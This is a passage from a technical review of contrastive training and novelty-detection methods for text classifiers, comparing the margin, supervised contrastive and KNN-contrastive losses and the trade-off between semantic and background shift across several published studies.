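At a temperature of 0.3, training pushes a very similar negative away about seven times as hard as one with a cosine similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, it pushes more than a thousand times as hard. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the pairs the encoder is most likely to confuse, such as a political headline about taxes and a business headline about taxes. It also weakens the push to widen a gap that already exists, and a new topic needs that gap. The studies described here use temperatures from 0.07 to 0.3, but they differ in too many other ways to show which value is best for novelty detection.

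### The margin loss

Zhou, Liu and Chen proposed the margin loss because the supervised contrastive loss stops separating classes so early. It uses h, the embedding before scaling to length 1, and ordinary squared distances. If N(i) contains the texts in the batch whose label differs from the anchor's, its two parts are

L_pos = Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ‖hᵢ − h_p‖²

L_neg = Σᵢ (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{n∈N(i)} max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²)

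and the loss is their sum divided by dM, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The first part pulls every pair with the same label together. The second pushes apart any pair with different labels whose squared distance is below the margin ξ.

A fixed margin would be hard to choose without examples of novel text, so Zhou, Liu and Chen compute it afresh for each batch as the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class:

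ξ = maxᵢ max_{p∈P(i)} ‖hᵢ − h_p‖²

In an example batch of four headlines, plotted on the style and topic axes used earlier, the political headlines lie at (0, 2) and (3, 2), and the business headlines at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distance is 9 between the political pair and 1 between the business pair, so the margin is 9. The first political headline has squared distances of 4 and 5 from the business headlines, which are 5 and 4 short of the margin. Over the whole batch, L_pos is 20, L_neg is 10, and the loss is 30/(2 × 4) = 3.75. Training would pull the political headlines together along the style axis, where they differ, and push the two classes apart.

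Zhou, Liu and Chen say that the aim is to make the difference between classes as large as possible. Yet with their adaptive margin, the loss stops pushing classes apart once every pair of texts from different classes is further apart than the widest pair within a class. It continues to pull texts of the same class together after that, because this pull depends only on the distance between them. This fits their conclusion that the improvement comes from more compact classes.

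Compact classes matter because the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance within classes. In the earlier example, the sports headline lay 2 units from each class mean and scored 2²/0.25 = 16. If training reduced the within-class variance to 0.0625 and the headline stayed where it was, its score would rise to 64.

Neither contrastive loss produces a classifier by itself, so the training program minimises a joint objective:

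L = L_CE + λ L_cont

L_CE is the cross-entropy, L_cont is either contrastive loss, and λ sets the balance between them. Zhou, Liu and Chen chose λ by looking at the contrastive loss and the classifier's accuracy on held-out ID data, and set it to 2 for both contrastive losses. They needed no novel texts for this choice, so an engineer who has none could choose λ the same way.

### Large gains on cross-task tests

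To test both losses, Zhou, Liu and Chen fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, on four ID datasets in turn:

- SST2 has 67,349 film-review sentences, labelled favourable or unfavourable.
- IMDB has 22,500 full-length film reviews with the same two labels.
- TREC-10 has 4,907 questions in six classes, according to the type of answer they seek.
- 20 Newsgroups has 15,056 posts from online discussion groups on 20 topics.

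The OOD texts came from the other tasks' datasets and from four other collections: two of sentence pairs for natural language inference, one of sentences for translation and one of image captions. SST2 and IMDB did not serve as OOD data for each other because they have the same classes. Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. The table gives the FPR95 of the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance.

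| Training | SST2 | IMDB | TREC-10 | 20 Newsgroups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 18.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 26.6% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| With margin loss | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.7% |

The margin loss cut the average share of missed OOD texts by more than three quarters, while the supervised contrastive loss raised it. Average AUROC was 98.5% with cross-entropy alone, 98.3% with the supervised contrastive loss and 99.5% with the margin loss. Early fading may explain part of the difference between the losses on two-class data such as SST2. It is less convincing for 20 Newsgroups, where the many classes should keep the push active for longer, but the supervised contrastive loss still made detection worse.

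The form of the margin loss mattered more than its use of squared distance instead of cosine. When Zhou, Liu and Chen used cosine distance in the margin loss in a follow-up experiment, the average FPR95 was 3.0%, still far below the 10.5% of the supervised contrastive loss. The margin loss also improved detection with smaller encoders, lowering the average FPR95 from 21.5% to 8.1% with BERT-base and from 9.3% to 2.0% with RoBERTa-base. Accuracy on the original classification task changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the main experiment.

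The choice of novelty score mattered more than the choice of loss. With cross-entropy alone, replacing maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance reduced the average FPR95 from 35.0% to 7.3%. Adding the margin loss but keeping the softmax score reduced it only to 33.7%.

About 80% of the total improvement across the four datasets came from SST2, where the FPR95 fell by 17.7 points. The largest single change was for newsgroup posts. Without the margin loss, 39.5% of them passed as film-review sentences, and with it none did. Those posts differ from film-review sentences in length and layout as well as subject. The gains on 20 Newsgroups were much smaller and less consistent. The margin loss improved detection for three of the seven OOD collections and made it slightly worse for the other four, including image captions.

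### Small gains on held-out classes

Zhou, Liu and Chen also ran a same-domain test. They removed one randomly chosen class from a dataset, trained on the rest and used the removed class as OOD data. They repeated this five times on each of the two datasets with enough classes.

| Training and score | TREC-10, AUROC | TREC-10, FPR95 | 20 Newsgroups, AUROC | 20 Newsgroups, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
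| Cross-entropy, softmax | 73.7% | 56.5% | 76.4% | 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 74.1% |
| Margin loss, softmax | 64.1% | 66.4% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 76.6% | 61.3% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

With the Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised the AUROC on 20 Newsgroups by only 1.3 points. On TREC-10 it raised the AUROC by 1.1 points but increased the FPR95 from 56.1% to 61.3%. No combination reached an AUROC of 80%, and at the usual threshold most texts from the removed class were still classified as familiar. The differences are small given that each result is an average over five random choices of the removed class, and the paper does not report how much the trials varied.

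The large gain therefore came where style differed as well as meaning. The comparison is imperfect because most of that gain came from SST2, which has only two classes, so removing one would leave too few to train a classifier. On 20 Newsgroups, the margin loss reduced the FPR95 by 1.3 points in the test with other datasets and 1.4 points in the test with removed classes. That eliminated about a sixth of the detector's misses on other datasets but only about a fiftieth on removed classes.

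TREC-10 illustrates why a removed class is harder to detect. Its classes are types of answer, so a question whose answer is a place can share its subject and most of its wording with one whose answer is a person. A detector that learns to separate the five remaining types may therefore not recognize the sixth as new.

### Gains on new intents

Intent-detection datasets also allow something close to a same-domain test. Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) used one such dataset, CLINC150, in *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained two encoders, BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time), with the supervised contrastive loss for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned each with cross-entropy for 10 more.

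They also gave each anchor an artificial positive. The training program computes g, the direction in which a small change to the input embedding would raise the cross-entropy fastest. It then moves the input a distance ε that way:

x_adv = x + ε g/‖g‖

For example, if g = (3, 4) and ε = 1.5, the input moves by (0.9, 1.2). The altered request keeps its label but is harder to classify, so training teaches the encoder to group it with the rest of its class. Changing the input this way avoids swapping or deleting words, which can change what a request means. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, values of ε between 1 and 2 worked best, and large values made detection worse.

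The main measure was the F1 score for novel requests, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged requests that are novel) and recall (the share of novel requests that the detector flags). Each result is an average over five runs with the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. The small version of CLINC150 has half as many training requests per intent as the full version.

| Encoder and data | Cross-entropy | Contrastive, then cross-entropy |
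|---|---|---|
| LSTM, full CLINC150 | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| LSTM, small CLINC150 | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| BERT, full CLINC150 | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| BERT, small CLINC150 | 62.6% | 64.5% |

With BERT on the full data, recall rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, so the detector caught about 26 more of the 1,000 novel requests. The gain was larger when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the training set, or about ten requests per intent, the LSTM's F1 rose from 42.2% to 50.1%. Ten examples give 45 same-label pairs to compare, which may be why a loss based on pairs helps when a class is small.

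Zeng and colleagues confirmed that training had changed the embeddings as intended. With BERT, the average variance within an intent fell by about a fifth, and the nearest intents moved further apart. The order of training also affected the results. With the LSTM, contrastive training followed by cross-entropy gave an F1 of 67.7%, and minimising both together gave 67.3%. Cross-entropy followed by contrastive training gave 63.4%, below the 65.2% of cross-entropy alone, and classification accuracy fell by 4 points. Zeng and colleagues explain that late contrastive training moves the embeddings without updating how they map to labels.

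Zhou, Liu and Chen, by contrast, saw detection get worse with supervised contrastive training. The two experiments used different encoders, data, training orders and batch compositions, and only Zeng and colleagues added artificial positives, so neither result refutes the other.

### Pulling together only near neighbours

Pulling a whole class together can create a new problem. Suppose the political headlines form two groups, one about elections and one about diplomacy, and a headline about a sports boycott falls between them. In a two-dimensional embedding, the election headlines might lie at angles of 0 and 10 degrees, the diplomatic ones at 80 and 90, and the boycott at 45. If training gathers all four political headlines at their average direction, they land at 45 degrees, exactly where the boycott headline is. (In practice, training would move the boycott headline as well.)

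Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, object to earlier contrastive methods because they pull the requests for each known intent into a compact group. This makes novel requests that lie between known intents easier to detect, but it may bring novel requests that lie inside one intent's region closer to familiar ones.

Their KNN-contrastive loss pulls the anchor only towards K(i), its k nearest neighbours with the same label:

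L_KNN = −Σᵢ (1/|K(i)|) Σ_{j∈K(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_j/τ) / ( exp(zᵢ·z_j/τ) + Σ_{n∈N(i)} exp(zᵢ·zₙ/τ) ) ]

With k = 1, the election headlines would meet at 5 degrees and the diplomatic ones at 85, so the boycott text would be 40 degrees from each group. The anchor's loss leaves out same-class texts that are not the anchor's neighbours, so it does not pull them toward the anchor or push them away.

In a mathematical appendix, Zhou, Liu and Qiu split this loss into one part that separates an anchor from distant members of its own class and another that draws the whole class together. But they get this split by multiplying and dividing by the same sum, so the opposing effects on distant members cancel. The loss does not close existing gaps within a class, but it does not actively create them either.

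Finding neighbours requires many texts at once, but a batch of 32 requests drawn from 150 intents contains, on average, only about 0.2 other requests with the anchor's label. Zhou, Liu and Qiu therefore keep a queue of 6,500 to 8,000 recent embeddings, which also supplies far more negatives than a batch could. A second copy of the encoder produces these embeddings. After each step, its parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main encoder's, and this slow change keeps older and newer embeddings comparable.

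They chose the local outlier factor as the novelty score. It compares the density of training texts around a new text with the density around its neighbours, and it does not assume that classes are Gaussian. They had tested that assumption on the embeddings from Zeng and colleagues' method, one dimension at a time. Even among the half of the dimensions that looked most Gaussian, an average of only 57% passed on CLINC150 and 21% on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

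The team tested the full method on CLINC150, on Stack Overflow questions and on BANKING, a collection of questions about online banking. For the last two, they randomly chose 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes as known and used the rest as OOD. The table compares their method with that of Zeng and colleagues, using BERT and the local outlier factor for both. It also shows the F1 that a detector would get by rejecting every text, assuming that the classes are equal in size. (For CLINC150 it uses the actual numbers of familiar and novel requests.)

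| Data | Reject everything | Supervised contrastive | KNN-contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, full | 31% | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| CLINC150, small | 31% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| BANKING, 25% known | 86% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| BANKING, 50% known | 67% | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| BANKING, 75% known | 40% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Stack Overflow, 25% known | 86% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| Stack Overflow, 50% known | 67% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
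| Stack Overflow, 75% known | 40% | 71.7% | 74.2% |

The KNN-contrastive method was better in all eight comparisons, by between 1 and 8 points. F1 scores can't be compared across rows, because F1 rises when novel texts make up more of the test. With 25% of Stack Overflow classes known, the supervised contrastive method did slightly worse than rejecting every text as novel would.

Of these tests, BANKING probably comes closest to changing only the meaning, since every question concerns the same service. Gains there were between 1 and 3 points. The Stack Overflow questions also come from a single source, but a new programming topic may bring distinctive product names, so a detector could recognise it from vocabulary alone.

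It is less clear that the gains come from restricting the pull to near neighbours within a class. The comparison changed several things at once, including the queue, the order of training and the loss. When Zhou, Liu and Qiu varied k from about 20 to 80 on CLINC150, the F1 for novel requests changed by roughly a point or less. A queue of 7,500 holds about 50 requests for each of 150 intents, so the larger values of k include almost the whole class. If the restriction had produced the 6-point gain, detection should have become much worse at those values. Zhou, Liu and Qiu credit the queue's extra negatives for the improvement on CLINC150.

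Mou, He and colleagues later used a similar neighbour-based loss in *Watch the Neighbors* (2022) to sort novel requests into new intents. They also aimed to preserve variety within the known classes, so that the encoder would not fit those classes too closely. This task starts with requests already known to be novel, so it does not test whether a detector can find them.

### Later text studies

Wang and Mine (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *One Stone, Four Birds*. They trained encoders with either cross-entropy or the supervised contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.1, then used the same distance to the nearest class mean for both. To create extra positives, they passed each request through the encoder twice with different dropout masks. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the two passes gave slightly different embeddings of the same words.

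About a quarter of the intents in each dataset served as out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, and the results are averages over three runs. FPR90 here means the share of familiar requests that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 90% of the novel ones.

| Data | Held-out intents | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, contrastive | FPR90, cross-entropy | FPR90, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
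| CLINC150 | 38 of 150 | 95.6% | 96.2% | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| BANKING | 20 of 77 | 92.7% | 93.4% | 18.9% | 15.7% |
| SNIPS | 2 of 7 | 96.6% | 97.4% | 9.2% | 4.3% |

In these same-domain tests, the contrastive loss raised AUROC by less than one point on every dataset. The reduction in false alarms was more useful, especially on BANKING, where about 3 fewer in every 100 ordinary requests would be referred unnecessarily. The SNIPS figures depend on only two held-out intents.

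The scores are probably higher than an engineer without novel examples would get, because Wang and Mine stopped training when the AUROC peaked on validation data that included novel requests. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative.

They also describe the SNIPS test as partly a background shift. One known and one novel intent both concern films, but one is to get information and the other is to plan a cinema visit. By Arora and colleagues' definitions, this is a semantic shift, because the novel intent is absent from the training labels. The shared subject makes it a demanding test of meaning, since the detector must distinguish the intents by what the person wants to do.

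In *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to build more meaning into the embedding. A separate model finds who did what to whom in each sentence. In "The senator criticised the budget", it would mark "the senator" as the actor, "criticised" as the action and "the budget" as the thing acted on. The system averages the token vectors for each role, joins these averages to the embedding of the whole sentence, and applies the margin loss to the combined vector. The network is also trained to identify a role when part of that role's representation is hidden.

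The aim is to give less weight to punctuation and filler words, which carry style more than meaning. The paper reports the best results on its benchmarks. But these are the same cross-task datasets that Zhou, Liu and Chen used, so the results cannot show whether the added roles made the detector respond to meaning.

### Do the labels help, and can known classes reveal unknown ones?

In contrastive training without labels, two altered copies of the same item are positives and all other items are negatives. Keshtmand and colleagues compared this version with cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss on images, at a temperature of 0.07. They used a Mahalanobis distance to each class, with a separate covariance for each.

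With CIFAR-10 as the training data and the closely related CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the AUROC was 78.4% for the label-free version, 87.5% for cross-entropy and 90.2% for the supervised contrastive loss. When the novel images were handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs, the label-free version was best at 98.8%, compared with 93.1% for cross-entropy and 95.1% for the supervised contrastive loss. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) likewise concludes that methods without labels perform poorly when novel data resemble the training data. This is probably because labels indicate which differences matter, while a label-free loss preserves any difference that distinguishes one item from another. Text detectors may behave similarly, but the image results cannot establish that.

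Keshtmand and colleagues also found that the advantage of contrastive training depended on the novelty score. When they replaced the class distances with a density estimate that ignored labels, the supervised contrastive loss scored 88.2% on the CIFAR-10 test and cross-entropy scored 88.3%. Compact classes seem to be most useful when the score measures distance to each class.

A more basic objection applies to both cross-entropy and contrastive training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a model trained only to distinguish known classes is poorly suited to finding novel data, because novel and familiar inputs can have overlapping features. A contrastive loss separates politics from business, but training includes no sports headlines, so a sports headline will not necessarily fall in the gap between the two classes. If the encoder has learned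 to associate words about money with business, it may place a headline about a footballer's transfer fee in the middle of the business class, and making that class more compact would not move the headline out of it.

The intent-detection gains show that training to separate known classes often helps detect unknown ones, but they don't refute the objection, because they are averages and many novel texts still go undetected. The number and variety of the known classes probably matter. An encoder that must distinguish 150 narrow intents has to represent many differences in what people want, some of which will also distinguish a new intent. Training an encoder only to separate favourable from unfavourable film reviews does much less to preserve differences of subject.

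## How do the gains on new topics compare with the losses on unfamiliar domains?

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on class labels halved the share of texts on new topics that a distance-based detector missed, but nearly tripled the share it missed from unfamiliar domains. These averages come from Chen and colleagues, who tested both kinds of shift with the same encoders in January 2023. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar trade-off four months later. In both studies, most or all of the gain on new topics came from training on labels, and a contrastive loss added little or nothing. The size of the decline on unfamiliar domains is less certain, because it varies with the encoder and because the test texts often differ greatly in length.

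### Eight tests with one encoder

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each of eight datasets, four of which tested new topics. For the two news collections, they trained on five classes of HuffPost or four classes of AG News and took the novel texts from the remaining classes. For ROSTD and CLINC150, they trained on the known requests and used requests outside the known intents as the novel texts.

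The other four tests covered background shift. The film reviews in SST2 and IMDB served as novel data for each other. Tweets and Wikipedia comments, both labelled for toxicity, were paired the same way.

The table gives the FPR95 of the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. Each figure averages four tests, with five training runs per test.

| Training | New classes | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
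| None (pre-trained encoder) | 70.7% | 29.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 33.9% | 81.0% |
| Cross-entropy and supervised contrastive loss | 38.2% | 82.6% |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss | 37.6% | 51.7% |

If these averages held for the news site, the pre-trained detector would let through 71 of every 100 sports headlines and 30 of every 100 political tweets. After fine-tuning with cross-entropy, it would let through 34 sports headlines and 81 tweets. A detector that scored texts at random would let through 95 of each at this threshold, so the fine-tuned detector would offer little protection against the tweets.

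Cross-entropy produced the whole gain on new classes. Adding either contrastive loss made the FPR95 about 4 points worse. The margin loss reduced the loss in detection on background shift, but the detector still missed far more of those texts than before fine-tuning. The supervised contrastive loss raised the background-shift AUROC from 72.3% to 76.7% but made the FPR95 slightly worse. It improved the overall ranking of those texts without moving more of them past the threshold.

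The same trade-off appears when the nearest-neighbour score replaces the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning lowered the FPR95 on new classes from 63.9% to 32.8% but raised it on background shift from 28.7% to 81.0%.

### Results on each dataset

The averages conceal large differences. This table gives the FPR95 for each test, along with the average length of the training and novel texts.

| Training data → novel data | Lengths | Pre-trained | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Margin |
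|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost → new classes | 30 → 29 | 90.1% | 58.2% | 67.0% | 59.3% |
| AG News → new classes | 23 → 21 | 87.6% | 64.1% | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| ROSTD → new requests | 7 → 7 | 31.3% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| CLINC150 → new requests | 8 → 9 | 73.3% | 12.3% | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| SST2 → IMDB | 19 → 230 | 0.0% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 32.6% |
| IMDB → SST2 | 230 → 19 | 1.5% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 4.7% |
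| Tweets → Wikipedia comments | 17 → 68 | 44.4% | 88.5% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Wikipedia comments → tweets | 68 → 17 | 73.7% | 96.3% | 94.6% | 96.9% |

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy eliminated 97% of the misses on ROSTD and 83% on CLINC150, but only 35% on HuffPost and 27% on AG News. More than half of the texts from unseen news classes were still classified as familiar. The news datasets are the closest to the sports-headline problem, and their results are much less encouraging than the average.

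The results on ROSTD are the weakest evidence that the detector responds to meaning. Its novel requests are subjective or vague, so they differ from the known ones in style as well as content, and the pre-trained encoder already caught about two thirds of them. CLINC150 is a better test, although its large number of classes may explain some of its advantage over news.

About 87% of the margin loss's improvement on background shift came from the two film-review tests. On toxicity data, it helped in one direction but not the other. Chen and colleagues also ran the same kind of cross-task test that Zhou, Liu and Chen had used to support the margin loss. The margin loss lowered the average FPR95 from 48.8% to 29.4% when the training data was SST2, but raised it from 15.8% to 18.5% when the training data was 20 Newsgroups.

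The SST2 result is far weaker than the 0.6% that Zhou, Liu and Chen reported with RoBERTa-large. The encoder does not explain the gap, because their average across four datasets was only 2.0% with RoBERTa-base. The amount of training data might explain it, since Chen and colleagues used 6,920 SST2 sentences, about a tenth as many as Zhou, Liu and Chen.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

Whether fine-tuning reduces the total number of misses depends on what kinds of novel text a system receives. Suppose that a share s of them are new topics in a familiar style and the rest are familiar topics from an unfamiliar domain. If fine-tuning lowers the FPR95 on new topics by G points and raises it on unfamiliar domains by L points, it reduces total misses when

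s × G > (1 − s) × L, or s > L / (G + L)

For RoBERTa-base, G is 36.8 and L is 51.1, so fine-tuning is worthwhile on this measure only if new topics make up more than 51.1/87.9, or 58%, of the novel texts. This break-even share is lower for the other two encoders that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Encoder | New classes, before → after | Background shift, before → after | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
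| RoBERTa-base | 70.7% → 33.9% | 29.9% → 81.0% | 58% |
| BERT-base | 75.0% → 33.1% | 60.6% → 85.1% | 37% |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.6% → 34.6% | 58.7% → 83.3% | 33% |

After fine-tuning, all three encoders detected background shift nearly equally well. They differed mainly in how well they detected it before fine-tuning, and RoBERTa-base, which started highest, lost the most. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with the margin loss instead of cross-entropy alone lowers its break-even share to 40%.

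The sizes of the gains and losses also depend on the baseline. The figures above use the vector of the special first token, which is a poor summary of meaning before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged all the token vectors from RoBERTa-base's first and last layers, the pre-trained encoder's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on new classes but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shift.

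Against this stronger baseline, fine-tuning gains 13.7 points on new classes instead of 36.8, and the break-even share rises to 77%. Nearly two thirds of the apparent benefit of labels therefore disappears with a different way of averaging the pre-trained vectors. (The fine-tuned detector in this comparison still uses the first token, and might also improve with averaging.)

The calculation assumes every miss is equally harmful, which suits the hospital that wants to review any unusual message. The publisher wants political tweets to pass, so it could ignore L and would benefit from fine-tuning at any value of s.

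### A second study with different training methods

Uppaal and colleagues compared the pre-trained RoBERTa-base with the same encoder after three kinds of fine-tuning, each lasting ten passes through the data. The first used cross-entropy alone, and the second added the supervised contrastive loss. The third, task-adaptive pre-training, first continued masked language modelling on the ID texts for three passes, to adapt the encoder to the writing before cross-entropy training on the labels.

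Uppaal and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as the training data in seven of their tests. They describe these as semantic shifts, but the novel texts came from different collections, so these are cross-task tests. The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance and includes Zhou, Liu and Chen's contrastive method, which Uppaal and colleagues used as a further comparison.

| Novel texts | Pre-trained | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Supervised contrastive | Zhou, Liu and Chen |
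|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film-review sentences) | 0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| MNLI (inference pairs) | 0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| RTE (inference pairs) | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| HuffPost news | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% | 38.3% |
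| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 0.5% |

The pre-trained detector missed nothing from six of the seven collections. On RTE, the best of the fine-tuned detectors missed 24.8%. Detectors trained with the three main methods missed an average of 18.5% to 20.0%, so the choice among those methods made little difference. Zhou, Liu and Chen's method nearly eliminated the misses for captions and assistant requests but increased them for news.

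Both studies include a background-shift test with IMDB as the training data and SST2 as the novel data. The FPR95 figures are for the Mahalanobis distance.

| Study | Pre-trained | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1.5% | 47.8% | 63.1% |
| Uppaal and colleagues | 0.4% | 61.8% | 80.0% |

The order is the same in both studies, and the supervised contrastive loss is clearly the worst. The larger drops in performance in the second study may reflect longer training, since Chen and colleagues stopped after five passes. A poorly chosen temperature is unlikely to explain them, because Uppaal and colleagues tried ten values from 0.1 to 1 and the FPR95 never fell below 75%.

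The paper's results come from single training runs. A smaller table supposedly averages three runs, but its figures are identical to the single-run figures in the main table, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Gaps of 60 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but gaps of 2 or 3 points between training methods could be.

### Did the contrastive loss help on unseen news classes?

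Uppaal and colleagues built a same-domain test by dividing the HuffPost data into known and novel classes, with sport, travel, food and science among the novel ones. Their main table gives identical results for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training on this test, which appears to be a copying error. The appendix lists the two separately, and its contrastive figures match the duplicated row almost exactly. The table in this report uses the appendix figures for the fine-tuned encoders.

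| Training | AUROC, nearest neighbour | FPR95, nearest neighbour | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 81.6% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 93.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 92.4% | 48.9% | 88.7% | 47.9% |
| Task-adaptive | 91.8% | 51.3% | 87.5% | 50.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | 92.5% | 46.5% | 87.7% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC by about 11 points, of which the contrastive loss contributed 0.1. With the Mahalanobis distance, cross-entropy gave a higher AUROC, but the contrastive loss gave a lower FPR95. Changing the temperature had a larger effect than adding the loss. Across the ten temperatures tested, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 ranged from 47.0% to 60.6%, with the best result at a temperature of 0.1.

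The measured benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the distance used. Fine-tuning raises AUROC by 11 points with the nearest-neighbour score but by more than 30 with the Mahalanobis distance, because the pre-trained encoder performs close to chance with the latter. Reporting only the Mahalanobis results would make the pre-trained encoder seem almost unable to detect new topics.

Chen and colleagues also used HuffPost news, and their pre-trained nearest-neighbour detector missed almost the same share of novel texts, 84.6%. Cross-entropy training reduced this to 56.5%, a smaller improvement than the drop to 48.9% in Uppaal and colleagues' study. The two studies divided the classes into known and novel differently. Uppaal and colleagues kept classes with similar meanings together, so "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" were both novel. This avoids requiring a detector to reject a text that could just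 as well belong to a known class, but it also makes the test easier.

*Text Meets Topology* (2025) proposes a way to vary this difficulty for collections of linked documents, such as papers that cite one another. A language model reads the names and descriptions of the classes and holds out either classes that each resemble a known class or classes that differ as much as possible from the known ones. Random selection serves as a baseline. Machine learning and theoretical computer science would be hard to tell apart because they share terminology, while machine learning and music would be easy. The same method would suit news, where a detector that flags sport as new might still classify economic policy as business.

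### How much of the loss is really about length?

Length alone nearly separates IMDB reviews from SST2 sentences, so a detector could tell them apart almost perfectly without its encoder recognising either domain's style. If detection collapses after fine-tuning, the detector may have lost only its sensitivity to length.

The toxicity data have a smaller difference in length, and the results there are less extreme. Averaged over the two directions, the pre-trained detector missed 0.8% of the film reviews and 59.0% of the toxicity data. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised those figures to 69.5% and 92.4%. The toxicity loss is about half as large, at 33 points compared with 69, mainly because the detector already missed most of the toxicity data before fine-tuning. Afterwards, its miss rate was close to the 95% that random scores would give.

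Text length also qualifies the claim by Uppaal and colleagues that pre-trained models are nearly perfect at detecting unfamiliar domains. In all their out-of-domain tests, the training texts were long, either IMDB reviews or newsgroup posts, and most of the novel texts were short. In the cross-task tests by Chen and colleagues, the pre-trained detector missed almost none of the novel texts when the training data were newsgroup posts, which averaged 289 tokens. It missed 35.8% when the training data were SST2 sentences and five of the six novel collections were also short, with averages between 10 and 48 tokens.

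But length can't explain everything, because IMDB reviews are nearly as long as newsgroup posts, and the pre-trained detector of Uppaal and colleagues missed only 1.2% of them. After fine-tuning, it missed between 15.0% and 20.6%. Subject and style both change in this test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of style. It does show that an encoder can recognise an unfamiliar source without a large difference in length, and that fine-tuning weakens this ability.

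Neither study includes the cleaner test, which would compare texts of similar length that share labels but come from different sources. Until such a test separates the effect of source from the effect of length, the 51-point average loss is better read as the loss on domains that also differ in length. An engineer could easily recover some of it by checking length separately.

### A score that keeps some sensitivity to background shift

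The losses so far come from detectors that measure where a text ends up in the embedding space. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, instead measure how a fine-tuned encoder processes the text on the way there. Their method, BLOOD, estimates how strongly a small change in one layer's vector h_l would alter the next layer's vector h_(l+1):

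φ_l(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂h_(l+1),i / ∂h_l,j)²

Each term is the squared effect of number j in one layer on number i in the next. If each layer had two numbers and the effects were 1, 2, 0 and 1, the score would be 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 6. Computing every term would be slow for vectors of 768 numbers, so BLOOD estimates the sum from 50 pairs of random vectors. Fine-tuning tends to smooth the transformations between layers for familiar texts, so a high score suggests that a text is novel. BLOOD needs the model's weights but not its training data.

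To test semantic shift, Jelenić and colleagues trained on the even-numbered groups of 20 Newsgroups and treated the odd-numbered groups as novel. To test background shift, they trained on SST2 and tested on Yelp reviews. The table gives AUROC over five runs for two fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ELECTRA was pretrained to spot replaced words.

| Encoder | Score | New newsgroups | Yelp reviews |
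|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | BLOOD, last layer | 61.6% | 62.7% |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis | 72.0% | 59.4% |
| RoBERTa | Maximum softmax probability | 69.5% | 54.3% |
| ELECTRA | BLOOD, last layer | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| ELECTRA | Mahalanobis | 64.2% | 39.3% |
| ELECTRA | Maximum softmax probability | 63.2% | 43.0% |

BLOOD was the best method on background shift and among the weaker ones on new topics, though its AUROC was nearly the same on both tests. It led on Yelp because the other methods' scores fell, and an AUROC of about 60% would still be of little use to the hospital.

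With fine-tuned ELECTRA, the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax score both tended to rate the novel texts, Yelp reviews, as more familiar than the film-review sentences. Jelenić and colleagues suspect this is because Yelp reviews are much longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion, which makes the classifier more confident. Their classifiers were also more accurate on Yelp than on the film sentences, as Arora and colleagues had found with a similar pair of datasets.

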